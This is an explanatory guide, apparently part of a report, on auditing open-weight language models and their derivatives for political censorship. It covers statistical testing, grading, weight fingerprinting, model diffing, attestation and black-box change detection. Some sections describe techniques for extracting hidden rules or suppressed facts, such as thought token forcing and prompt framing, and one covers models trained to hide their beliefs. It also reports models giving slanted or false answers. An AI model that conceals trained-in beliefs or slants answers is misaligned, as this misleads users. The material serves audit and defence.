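A model can refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. Pan and Xu put each question to most of their models in 100 separate conversations, in random order. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. CEIAS asked each question once per language at temperature zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. This requires fewer queries, but it can't measure how often users get a given answer at ordinary settings.

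A test needs a wide range of questions, even if each one is repeated many times. A hundred answers about Tiananmen Square give a precise estimate for that topic but no information about Tibet. In their statistical comparison, Pan and Xu therefore treated each model as having 145 observations, one per question, instead of 14,500. By that method, the Chinese model ChatGLM had a refusal rate 9.9 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's, with a margin of error of about 6.8 points. Counting every answer as independent would have made the margin look about ten times smaller.

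Because both models get the same questions, the auditor can also count how many responses changed in each direction. Suppose the derivative usually refuses ten questions that the original usually answers, and usually answers two that the original usually refuses. If the alteration had no effect, each of those twelve changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of a change, though it is weaker if the auditor ran many comparisons and picked out the most striking.

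### Grading without knowing the source

Graders who know which model wrote an answer may see what they expect. The auditor should remove the model names and mix the two sets of answers before grading, and match the grades to the models only afterwards.

Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". This rule agreed with human and AI judgments more than 90% of the time. Accuracy was harder to grade, and their method agreed with human judgments in 83% of cases. Since it disagreed in about one case in six, a gap of a few points between two models' accuracy could come from the grading.

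A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it has political leanings. *Propaganda is All You Need* (2024) points out that a grader's scores therefore show only how far an answer departs from the grader's own leanings, and recommends using several models. Using the same grader to compare a derivative with its original removes part of this problem. But if the grader treats one government's claim as fact, it will miss the slant in a derivative that repeats the claim.

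An AI grader that agrees with people on refusals in English may do badly on slant in Arabic. For each language, at least two people who read it should therefore grade a random sample of answers from each model. The auditor should publish how closely their grades match the AI grader's for each language and each kind of result.

### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a model refuses half the questions and criticises the Chinese government in its answers to the rest. Ozerov's scale runs from −1 for a critical answer to +1 for a pro-China one, and readers can choose how to count refusals. If a refusal counts as 0, this model scores −0.5. If it counts as +1, the model scores 0, and if refusals are excluded, it scores −1. The same answers can make the model look balanced or as critical as the scale allows. Reporting refusal, deflection, slant and factual error separately avoids this problem.

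In Pan and Xu's results, which model ranks worst depends on whether the ranking uses refusals or accuracy. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, more than any other model, but only about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate, which is within the 6–10% range of the non-Chinese models. DeepSeek refused about 36% but ranked worst on accuracy, with about 22% of its responses completely inaccurate.

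"Completely inaccurate" covers several kinds of failure. One Chinese model disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another reply described internet censorship as lawful management and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. An auditor would class the second as an omission and the third as a factual error, and only the third is likely to look absurd to a user who checks it.

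Pan and Xu also measured the length of answers and found that Chinese models generally wrote less, even excluding refusals. But by that measure, GPT-4's answers were shorter than ChatGLM's, so a short answer is weak evidence of censorship.

Their study included no Qwen model, and seven of the nine models dated from 2023. Since then, refusals have become a less useful sign. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model still often refused political questions, but that other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Liu and colleagues found that the form of evasion also depends on the language, shifting from refusal towards deflection in Chinese. An auditor who counted only refusals could mistake that shift for greater openness.

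Qwen3 can slant an answer without refusing the question. When the China Media Project asked it about China's international reputation, it said that the world viewed China increasingly positively. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that views of China were broadly negative, though improving. Qwen3's answer mentioned China's renewable energy and poverty reduction, which are real achievements, so a fact-checker checking it item by item might have found little to correct.

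The China Media Project then wrote the first line of the model's reasoning, a technique called thought token forcing. The line had the model recall its "fine-tuning knowledge" of what to say about China and begin a numbered list. Every time, Qwen3 completed the list with rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive". When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rules called for neutral and objective language.

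This list is not a copy of Alibaba's training instructions. The forced line prompted the model for rules, so it would probably have produced some in any case. The difference between countries is better evidence, because the researchers used the same technique for all four. An auditor can apply the technique to a derivative and its original, but should treat any difference as a lead to check against the two models' ordinary answers.

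Results also depend on the version. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests and has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Yet Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages when Colville and colleagues tested it. A deployer whose Qwen-based chatbot can discuss Tiananmen has therefore not necessarily removed any censorship.

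### What each kind of test can miss

Political compass tests and voter-advice questionnaires conveniently turn answers into a position or a party match. But both usually force a choice, and Ozerov found that requiring yes-or-no answers to questions about China changed the results, sometimes substantially. It also made the models much more likely to reason about which answer they were expected to give. A derivative could therefore differ from the original model on a questionnaire but not in conversation, or the reverse.

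| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Political compass | A shift on broad economic and social scales | False statements, border disputes and the politics of a particular country |
| Voter-advice questionnaire | Changes on the policies at issue in one election | Subjects on which the parties agree, and changes too small to alter the party match |
| Open questions with known facts | Refusals, omissions and false statements | Slant built from true statements, and questions of opinion |
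| Paired questions about countries | Different treatment of similar cases | Errors or slant that affect both countries equally |

Open-ended questions about known facts are the best starting point for most audits, because they come closest to ordinary use and allow all four kinds of result. The auditor has to list the required facts in advance. Pan and Xu, for example, accepted an answer about Gao Yu only if it said that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. An answer key like this works for facts such as arrests and dates, but not for matters of opinion such as whether Taiwan should be independent.

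Paired questions help with such disputes. An auditor can ask the original and the derivative about two secession movements and check whether each answer gives both sides' arguments. No pair is perfect, since the facts about any two countries differ, but those facts are the same for both models. If the original treats the two movements alike and the derivative doesn't, differences between the countries can't explain the change.

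The scoring still limits what paired questions reveal. CEIAS counted only the insertion of Chinese content, so a false answer about Kenya could get a perfect score. *VAL-Bench* (2025) uses 115,000 pairs of prompts, each pair framing the same controversy from opposing sides, to test whether a model keeps the same position. A model trained to take one party's side every time could therefore score very well.

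The choice of subjects has a similar effect. The government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute ranks models by whether they take positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). The ranking suits an Estonian ministry choosing a chatbot, but a high rank shows little about how a model treats China or Estonia's own government. An auditor should choose a test that could reveal the alleged change, then add unrelated subjects to see how far the change extends.

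### A worked example: Interpretic's edited Qwen

On 31 October 2026, the company Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B whose weights it had edited to remove political censorship. It tested the original and edited models in Chinese with Pan and Xu's questions, and a language model graded each answer as censored or not. On the 113 questions Interpretic classed as politically sensitive, the grader judged 98 of the original model's answers censored, compared with 4 of the edited model's, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*.

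The shares are 98/113 = 86.7% and 4/113 = 3.5%. To estimate how much they might vary with a different sample of similar questions, an auditor can compute a 95% interval. The Wilson formula works well even when a share is close to 0% or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For the original model, the formula gives 0.855 ± 0.063, or about 79% to 92%. For the edited model, it gives 0.051 ± 0.037, or about 1% to 9%.

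The intervals are far apart, and the question-by-question comparison is just as clear. Interpretic's totals don't show which answers changed, but the number of censored answers fell by 94, so at least 94 questions went from censored to uncensored and at most 4 went the other way. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain a drop this large.

Grading errors can't easily explain the difference either. If half of the edited model's 113 answers were censored, the grader would have had to miss more than 50 of them while still flagging so many of the original model's. We can be much less sure that the true figure is 3.5% and not, say, 10%, because the intervals account only for chance in the choice of questions, and a few missed answers would raise so small a share considerably.

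It is unclear where the number 113 comes from, since Pan and Xu marked 30 of their 145 questions as less sensitive, which leaves 115. If Interpretic dropped two of those, the effect is small, because even if the edited model had censored both answers, its share of censored answers would rise only to 6/115, or 5.2%. If Interpretic drew up its own list of sensitive questions, an auditor would need to see it.

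Interpretic didn't name the grading model or say whether people had checked any of its judgments. This matters most for answers that fluently repeat the government's account, because one model might classify them as censored and another as full replies. If Interpretic's grader classified them as full replies, the 3.5% would cover refusals and evasions but leave out slant.

The company tested the political questions only in Chinese and lists this as a limitation. The edit may work less well in English or Malay, and the original may also censor less in those languages, leaving less to remove. Ozerov tested other retrained Qwen models and found that several leaned less towards China than the original, but that the original's lean could still "creep out", which is a reason for some caution here.

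Interpretic also cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct, and its figures don't measure accuracy. In Frank's experiments, one of the four models invented historical events after he removed its political direction. An edited Qwen that did the same could still score 3.5% on a test of censorship.

Interpretic tested its own product on a public set of questions. It published no paper or code, so outsiders can't tell whether it also used those questions to find the edit. If it did, the result would probably overstate how well the edit works on other questions. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication.

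Anyone with suitable hardware can make this comparison, because both models are available for download. Asking each model all 145 questions 20 times in each of two languages would produce 11,600 answers. An AI grader could sort them, and human readers could check a few hundred and compare the factual claims with an answer key. The most informative addition would be a set of new questions written by someone who had not seen the edited model's answers.

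## Checking the model files

To compare a derivative with its original, an auditor has to know what the original is, and deployers don't always disclose it. Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count that found more than 60% of the site's models documented no parent. An auditor who has the files can often identify the parent anyway, and can learn something about what later training changed.

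### Identifying the parent

A published model usually has three main kinds of file. A configuration file describes the architecture, such as the number and width of the layers. A tokenizer file lists the tokens the model reads and writes. The weight files, which are the largest, contain the parameters. The first two take minutes to check, but a match in them is weak evidence that one model was built from another, because anyone can copy a published design or vocabulary and train new weights for it. A match between the weights is much stronger evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two teams that train the same design on the same text still end up with different weights. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually changes them only slightly.

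The simplest score puts both models' weights in the same order, as lists a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool calculates the score from samples, so it reads 100–300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

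Other scores are harder to interpret. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how much the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, then correlates the layer-by-layer curves of two models. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, and derived ones above 0.9. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a score of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. The score is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than a match across millions of individual weights because each curve has only one number per layer.

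*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units whose order is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Fine-tuning keeps the order. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other. The matches come out in random order if the models are unrelated, but if one derives from the other, the first unit matches the first, the second matches the second, and so on. The test turns this agreement into a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as much agreement between independently trained models.

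Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. For the 69 related pairs, the p-values were practically zero, even when a developer had trained the derivative on 750 billion more tokens. For unrelated pairs, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an investigator who treated anything below 0.05 as proof would wrongly accuse one unrelated model in twenty. A much stricter threshold of one in a billion would still catch every related pair in the study. Comparing outputs worked much worse. By that measure, Meta's CodeLlama looked less like its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models did.

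Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines several scores into a probability and reports a match only at 0.90 or above. In its main test, it attributed all 13 derivatives to the right parent and gave no false match among 107 unrelated pairs, the highest of which scored 0.66. This is a good record, but the test was small, and finding no false matches in 107 pairs is compatible with a true false-match rate of nearly 3%.

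Weight comparisons also have limits. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after fine-tuning, which defeats the simpler tests, although Zhu and colleagues built a second test that withstands shuffling. No weight test can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. A model trained on DeepSeek's answers could therefore repeat the Chinese government's line and still count as unrelated to DeepSeek. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may also be unable to distinguish derivatives of Mistral-7B version 0.1 from those of version 0.3, and an auditor needs the exact version to compare political answers fairly. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) presents a method meant to make such finer distinctions by comparing the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly.

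### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

South Korea's programme for home-grown AI requires contestants to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyeon, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that the Korean company Upstage had derived its entry, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found that certain normalisation weights, which rescale a model's activations in each layer, were 96.8% similar in the two models.

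A high cosine is weak evidence here because these multipliers start at 1 and tend to stay positive, so any two sets of them will have a high cosine. For example, a = (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and b = (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.987, even though b is low where a is high. Subtracting each list's average before computing the cosine gives the correlation, which is −1 in this example.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction and added the comparisons that the original accusation lacked, using INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE. The table shows the paper's results alongside those for Pangu and Mistral.

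| Score | Known derivative | Unrelated models | Disputed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of normalisation weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 (Solar and GLM) |
| Correlation of normalisation weights | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 (Solar and GLM) |
| Correlation of layer-by-layer variation | above 0.9 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.927 (Pangu and Qwen) |
| Cosine of sampled main weights | 0.998 | 0.003 | not reported |

Even before the correction, Solar was less similar to GLM than the unrelated Phi was. Sionic AI revised its conclusion, but cautioned that normalisation weights alone can't prove or disprove where a model came from. Asia Business Daily reports that, according to Upstage, these weights make up about 0.0004% of Solar's parameters.

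Upstage's other evidence was stronger, because outsiders could not have got it from the files. The day after the accusation, Upstage disclosed the model's training record at a public session in Seoul. A developer who trained a model from random numbers can show how it improved from the beginning, and such a record is hard to fake convincingly.

Upstage also faced an allegation about code. It acknowledged using parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face to make Solar easier to run, and said it had corrected the licence wording, according to Digital Today. Borrowing such code doesn't show who trained the weights. The science ministry later found that every team except Naver Cloud had met the requirements for designing and training its own model. It treated the complaints about how Upstage and SK Telecom credited their references as an ethical shortcoming, according to Inven Global's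 *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*.

Naver Cloud's case was about one component, an encoder, which converts input such as images into numbers the rest of the model can use. Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed one made up only a small part of the model. A single score for a whole model could miss a borrowed component that small. Zhu and colleagues' method can compare components separately, and they used it to identify the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

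### Rakuten AI 3.0 and Composer 2

On 17 March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, developed in a government-backed programme, and described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Rakuten's description on Hugging Face credits "the best from the open-source community" without naming a base model, but the configuration file gives the model type as "deepseek_v3". KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the model's 61 layers and their width of 7,168 match DeepSeek V3 exactly. The total of 671 billion parameters also matches.

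These details prove that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design. By far the most likely explanation is that it also used DeepSeek's weights, since training a model of that size from scratch is very expensive and Rakuten (2026) calls the release "fine-tuned". Comparing the two sets of weights would provide the strict proof that these details don't. KOCPC goes too far when it calls the model just a repackaged DeepSeek V3, because a configuration file can't show how much Rakuten's own training changed the answers. That change is what matters to a Japanese ministry, because the original V3 censored most of the sensitive questions in Perplexity's test, and a buyer who doesn't know the model is based on V3 has no reason to check for censorship.

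KOCPC also reports that Rakuten removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file and added a notice file. The licence allows commercial use and modification but requires anyone who redistributes the work to keep the copyright notice, so the complaint is about credit rather than use.

The same month, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, which used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*. Cursor offers Composer 2 as a service and has not published its weights, so outsiders can't apply any of the tests above. A customer could still require access to the files, or a named base model, in the contract.

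### Reading what the retraining was about

Because the difference between two sets of weights doesn't reveal the purpose of the retraining, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead. Their method takes four steps:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the original's activations from the derivative's at each of the first five tokens, and average the difference over all the texts: δ = mean(h_derivative − h_original).
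3. Translate δ into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever word is there.
4. Add a scaled-up δ to the derivative's activations, as a steering vector, and read what it writes.

The web text need not be related to the retraining. One test model was retrained on examples of risky financial advice, and its δ translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". When steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

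Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent, let it ask each model five questions, and asked it what the retraining had been for. The agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation data. However, the first agent gave a largely complete description for only 30% of the models.

The method works best when all the training examples share a subject. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples made the traces much fainter, and when there were as many ordinary texts as training examples, the agent usually failed. General chat training left little or no trace. A deployer who mixes political examples into a large set of ordinary conversations, perhaps just to preserve the model's other abilities, would therefore be hard to catch this way. Few of the test models had anything to do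 with politics, though one had learned false facts about abortion in Kansas.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a method that copes better with mixed data. Before choosing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. For each token v and preceding text x, Kocher and colleagues computed

Δ(v, x) = score_derivative(v, x) − score_original(v, x)

They did this at 30 positions in each of about 1,000 ordinary texts and counted how often each token was among the 100 with the largest increases. This detects words that training has made slightly more likely, even if they are still too unlikely to appear in an answer. It outperformed Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including two parts ordinary text to one part training data.

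In a harder test, researchers had trained a model to hold 52 odd beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, and then to hide them. The resulting word list pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked high because one belief was that the systems favoured recipes containing it. A belief about answers in Spanish showed up only when the reference texts included Spanish, so someone checking a Malay chatbot should include Malay texts.

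A word list reveals a subject but not the model's position on it. "Taiwan" might rank high whether the deployer trained the model to affirm the island's independence or to deny it, so the investigator would still have to ask the model about Taiwan. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains a model to describe activation differences in sentences rather than a word list. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Both papers are relevant to a chatbot that changes its politics only in certain circumstances.

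Sometimes the models being compared have different designs, as when a ministry is choosing between Qwen and Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained software to sort the activations of two such models into patterns they share and patterns only one of them has. They found a pattern in Qwen3-8B that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. They also found a pattern for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B.

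Most of the patterns the software flagged matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected the ideological ones because of earlier research. The Chinese pattern appeared in every training run, but the American one did not. Their method also worked poorly in early attempts to compare a model with its own derivative, so it is better suited to choosing a base model than to investigating an altered one. It can't show whether a developer put a pattern in the model on purpose.

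### Facts that a censored model still holds

A model may give a false answer about Xinjiang because it lacks the facts or because it was trained not to state them. Casademunt and colleagues tested ways to distinguish these causes on two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately, and set aside ten of these for tuning their methods. For the other 90, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and checked them with another American model.

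Three methods worked best at getting the censored models to state these facts:

- **Leaving out the chat format.** The researchers gave the model an unfinished document in which a "Chinese AI" refuses a question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it, and let the model continue the text.
- **Adding examples.** They put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one.
- **Training for honesty.** They fine-tuned the model on honest answers that had nothing to do with China.

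Over ten attempts at each question, the unaltered 8-billion-parameter model's answers included 26% of the facts, and the honesty-trained version's included 73%. The honesty training data contained none of these facts, so they must already have been in the model. The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5, but no method eliminated false answers.

The low starting scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions, so they don't show how often Qwen3 gives ordinary users misleading answers. The comparison between methods is more reliable. An investigator can use the same methods on a derivative and its original. If both output the facts when prompted this way but only the original outputs them in ordinary chat, the retraining probably suppressed the facts without erasing them. If the derivative never outputs them, it may have lost them,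 or the methods may have failed.

The study also found that training on a standard set of chat examples, with no emphasis on honesty, made answers more truthful. That may help explain why Ito and Takaguchi found less evasion in Chinese models that developers had adapted for Japan. Training on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek reduced truthfulness. A deployer can therefore weaken or strengthen political censorship with training data that contains nothing about politics.

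Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a censored model can detect its own falsehoods. They showed the model one of its own answers, said another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored models did this nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the models directly to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An auditor without an uncensored grader in the right language could use the first method to pick out answers for human checking.

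### Why clean files do not prove a clean service

All these tests examine the model's files, which are only part of the service people use. A deployer can publish an unaltered copy of Qwen and still run it with a political system prompt, a filter or a steering vector, none of which changes the weights. The steering vector can be stored in a small file anywhere on the server. An investigator with access to the server should therefore also examine the software that runs the model, its settings, and any component that handles a question before the model or an answer after it. The chat template, a small text that usually comes with the model and formats each conversation, should also be checked because it can contain a default system prompt.

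Signed files solve part of this problem. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes completely if even one parameter changes. It then signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the ministry's files pass, they are exactly the files the publisher released. If they fail, someone has changed them, but perhaps only to compress them. The check can't show whether the model is politically slanted, because a developer can sign a heavily slanted model too.

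To link the files to a running service, the deployer needs remote attestation, which recent server processors and some AI chips support. It works as follows:

1. As the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads into a protected area of memory. That software can in turn check the hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters before it uses them.
2. The user's software sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server can't reuse an old report.
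3. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes and the random number, with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The user's software compares the hashes with a published list, and accepts the connection only if they match and the encrypted connection ends inside the protected area.

With this in place, a deployer could not add a steering vector to the approved software without changing the hashes. But someone still has to read the approved source code and confirm that it produces the listed hashes. If the code fetches its system prompt from another computer after starting, the prompt can change while the hashes stay the same. A chatbot's document collection or web search results can change in the same way. Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. Users' software must check every connection, because a deployer could otherwise send the auditor to an attested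 server and everyone else to a different one.

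## Testing a model reached only through a service

Most people who want to check a political chatbot can't inspect its files or its server. They can only type questions and read the answers or, on some services, send requests from a program that can also set options such as the temperature. A test that uses only a model's outputs is called a black-box test.

Someone who can reach a model only through a service may want to know which base model it runs, whether it has changed since last month, or whether anyone has altered its politics. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose a ministry launches a chatbot that runs an unmodified Qwen with a political system prompt. A test of its origin will correctly identify Qwen, and monthly checks will find no change because the prompt was present from launch. If the hosting company later compresses the model to save money,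 the checks may detect a change even though nobody altered the chatbot's politics.

A service can also run the right model and still behave differently. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. All three services' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, meaning their answers to a set of test questions matched that model's. Yet they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers suspect the resellers reduced the model's reasoning to cut costs.

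One of the same resellers sold a model labeled GPT-4o-mini whose answers looked most like those of Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of graduate-level questions, that Qwen model scores 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6%, so a buyer who checked only general ability might not have noticed the difference. A company that built a chatbot on this service could have given its users a Chinese model's political defaults without knowing it.

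### Fingerprinting with chosen questions

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, built a fingerprinting tool that several later studies use. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collected about 50 prompts. A good prompt gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts. Some ask who created the model, make a harmful request, ask whether climate change is real, or mix several languages.
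2. A search program picked the eight prompts that worked best together.
3. The researchers put these to 42 models under many combinations of system prompt and sampling settings, and trained a small classifier on the answers.
4. To identify an unknown service, the tool sends it the eight prompts, and the classifier picks the closest of the 42 models.

The tool picked the right model more than 95% of the time without knowing the system prompt. It is good at identifying a base model, but it can't show whether someone has added a political system prompt, because the researchers designed it to ignore differences between system prompts.

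Fine-tuned models are much harder to trace. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, took 22 models with a documented parent and tested how well several tools could pick that parent from up to 19 candidates. LLMmap got 5 right. Zeng and colleagues' own method got all 22 by using more information. It gives each model 971 multiple-choice questions, repeats each question with 13 small edits, and records how every edit shifts the probabilities of options A, B, C and D. A derivative's probabilities tend to shift in the same directions as its parent's.

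The test takes 13,594 requests per model, and the service has to reveal the probabilities, which a public chatbot rarely does. The correct parent model was also always among the candidates, which an auditor can't count on. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a model's outputs as a less reliable guide to its lineage than its files, because outputs vary more by chance.

Checking a reseller against a developer's official service is easier. *KBF* (2026) presents a way to fingerprint a model by the limits of its knowledge. The method detected all 155 substitutions tested and gave no false positives in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. A ministry's chatbot usually has no official version to compare it with, but an auditor who can run the suspected base model can use that instead.

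If the service is already offline, a journalist may have only saved answers to other people's questions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls identifying a model from such answers passive fingerprinting. The identification will usually be less certain because the journalist can't send the prompts that best separate one model from another.

### Comparing two sets of outputs

A fingerprint picks the closest known model. To test whether a service behaves exactly like one particular reference model, an auditor can compare samples of their outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the standard method:

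1. Choose a set of prompts, for example 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each from the service and ten from the reference model, with the same settings.
3. For any two continuations of the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Compute D = (average count for two service texts) + (average count for two reference texts) − 2 × (average count for one of each).
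5. Shuffle the texts between the two groups many times and recompute D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, report a difference.

Suppose two texts from the service match in 12 positions on average, two texts from the reference model match in 11, and a text from the service matches one from the reference model in 9. Then D = 12 + 11 − (2 × 9) = 5. If the service ran the reference model unaltered, D would be close to zero.

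A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With ten continuations per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. The fine-tuning data did not have to resemble the test prompts, since training on computer code detectably changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

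An auditor could detect that a deployer has fine-tuned a model without asking the model any political questions, but detecting a change is not evidence that the model's politics changed. In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar but could not show why a service differed.

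Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones ran the wrong model. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of services running the right model. The output comparison missed 19% and wrongly flagged 5%.

Differences between honest hosts complicate these comparisons. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several hosts with randomness switched off. The outputs never exactly matched those the same models produced on the researchers' own computers.

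*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for such differences. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers is to it:

z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor then picks the temperature that makes the scores average about zero, which removes differences that affect all answers alike. A different model should still produce some answers with a z above 3. If it produces more of them than an honest service's settings would explain, the test flags the service.

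With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, API-TAIL had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Under the same allowance for honest variation, neither Gao and colleagues' test nor the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected the substitution at all. But API-TAIL counts a default system prompt as an honest difference, so a service whose only alteration is a political instruction may pass.

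### Watching for changes over time

An auditor monitoring a service needs a test cheap enough to run every day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

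Hourly monitoring of 189 services for over four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per service at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The method can't identify the cause of a change. When asked, two hosts did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter provide the probabilities the method needs.

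A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only text. It uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. With the temperature at zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it may give either. Even a tiny change to the weights can make it give only one of them. To find such prompts, the researchers sent short random ones three times each and kept any that produced more than one first word. They found at least one for 78% of 131 services.

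In an earlier run, they checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service.

These methods suit changes that affect every request, such as new weights or a rewritten system prompt. They would probably miss a filter that reacts only to certain words, a new document about a border dispute, or a steering vector that the software adds only to political questions, because these may not affect the answer to "x". An auditor looking for a political change therefore also has to keep asking political questions.

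### How many political questions a test needs

The auditor puts a fixed set of political questions to the service at regular intervals, and to the reference model if one is available. Suppose the original refuses 10% of such questions and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 20%. The usual formula for the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

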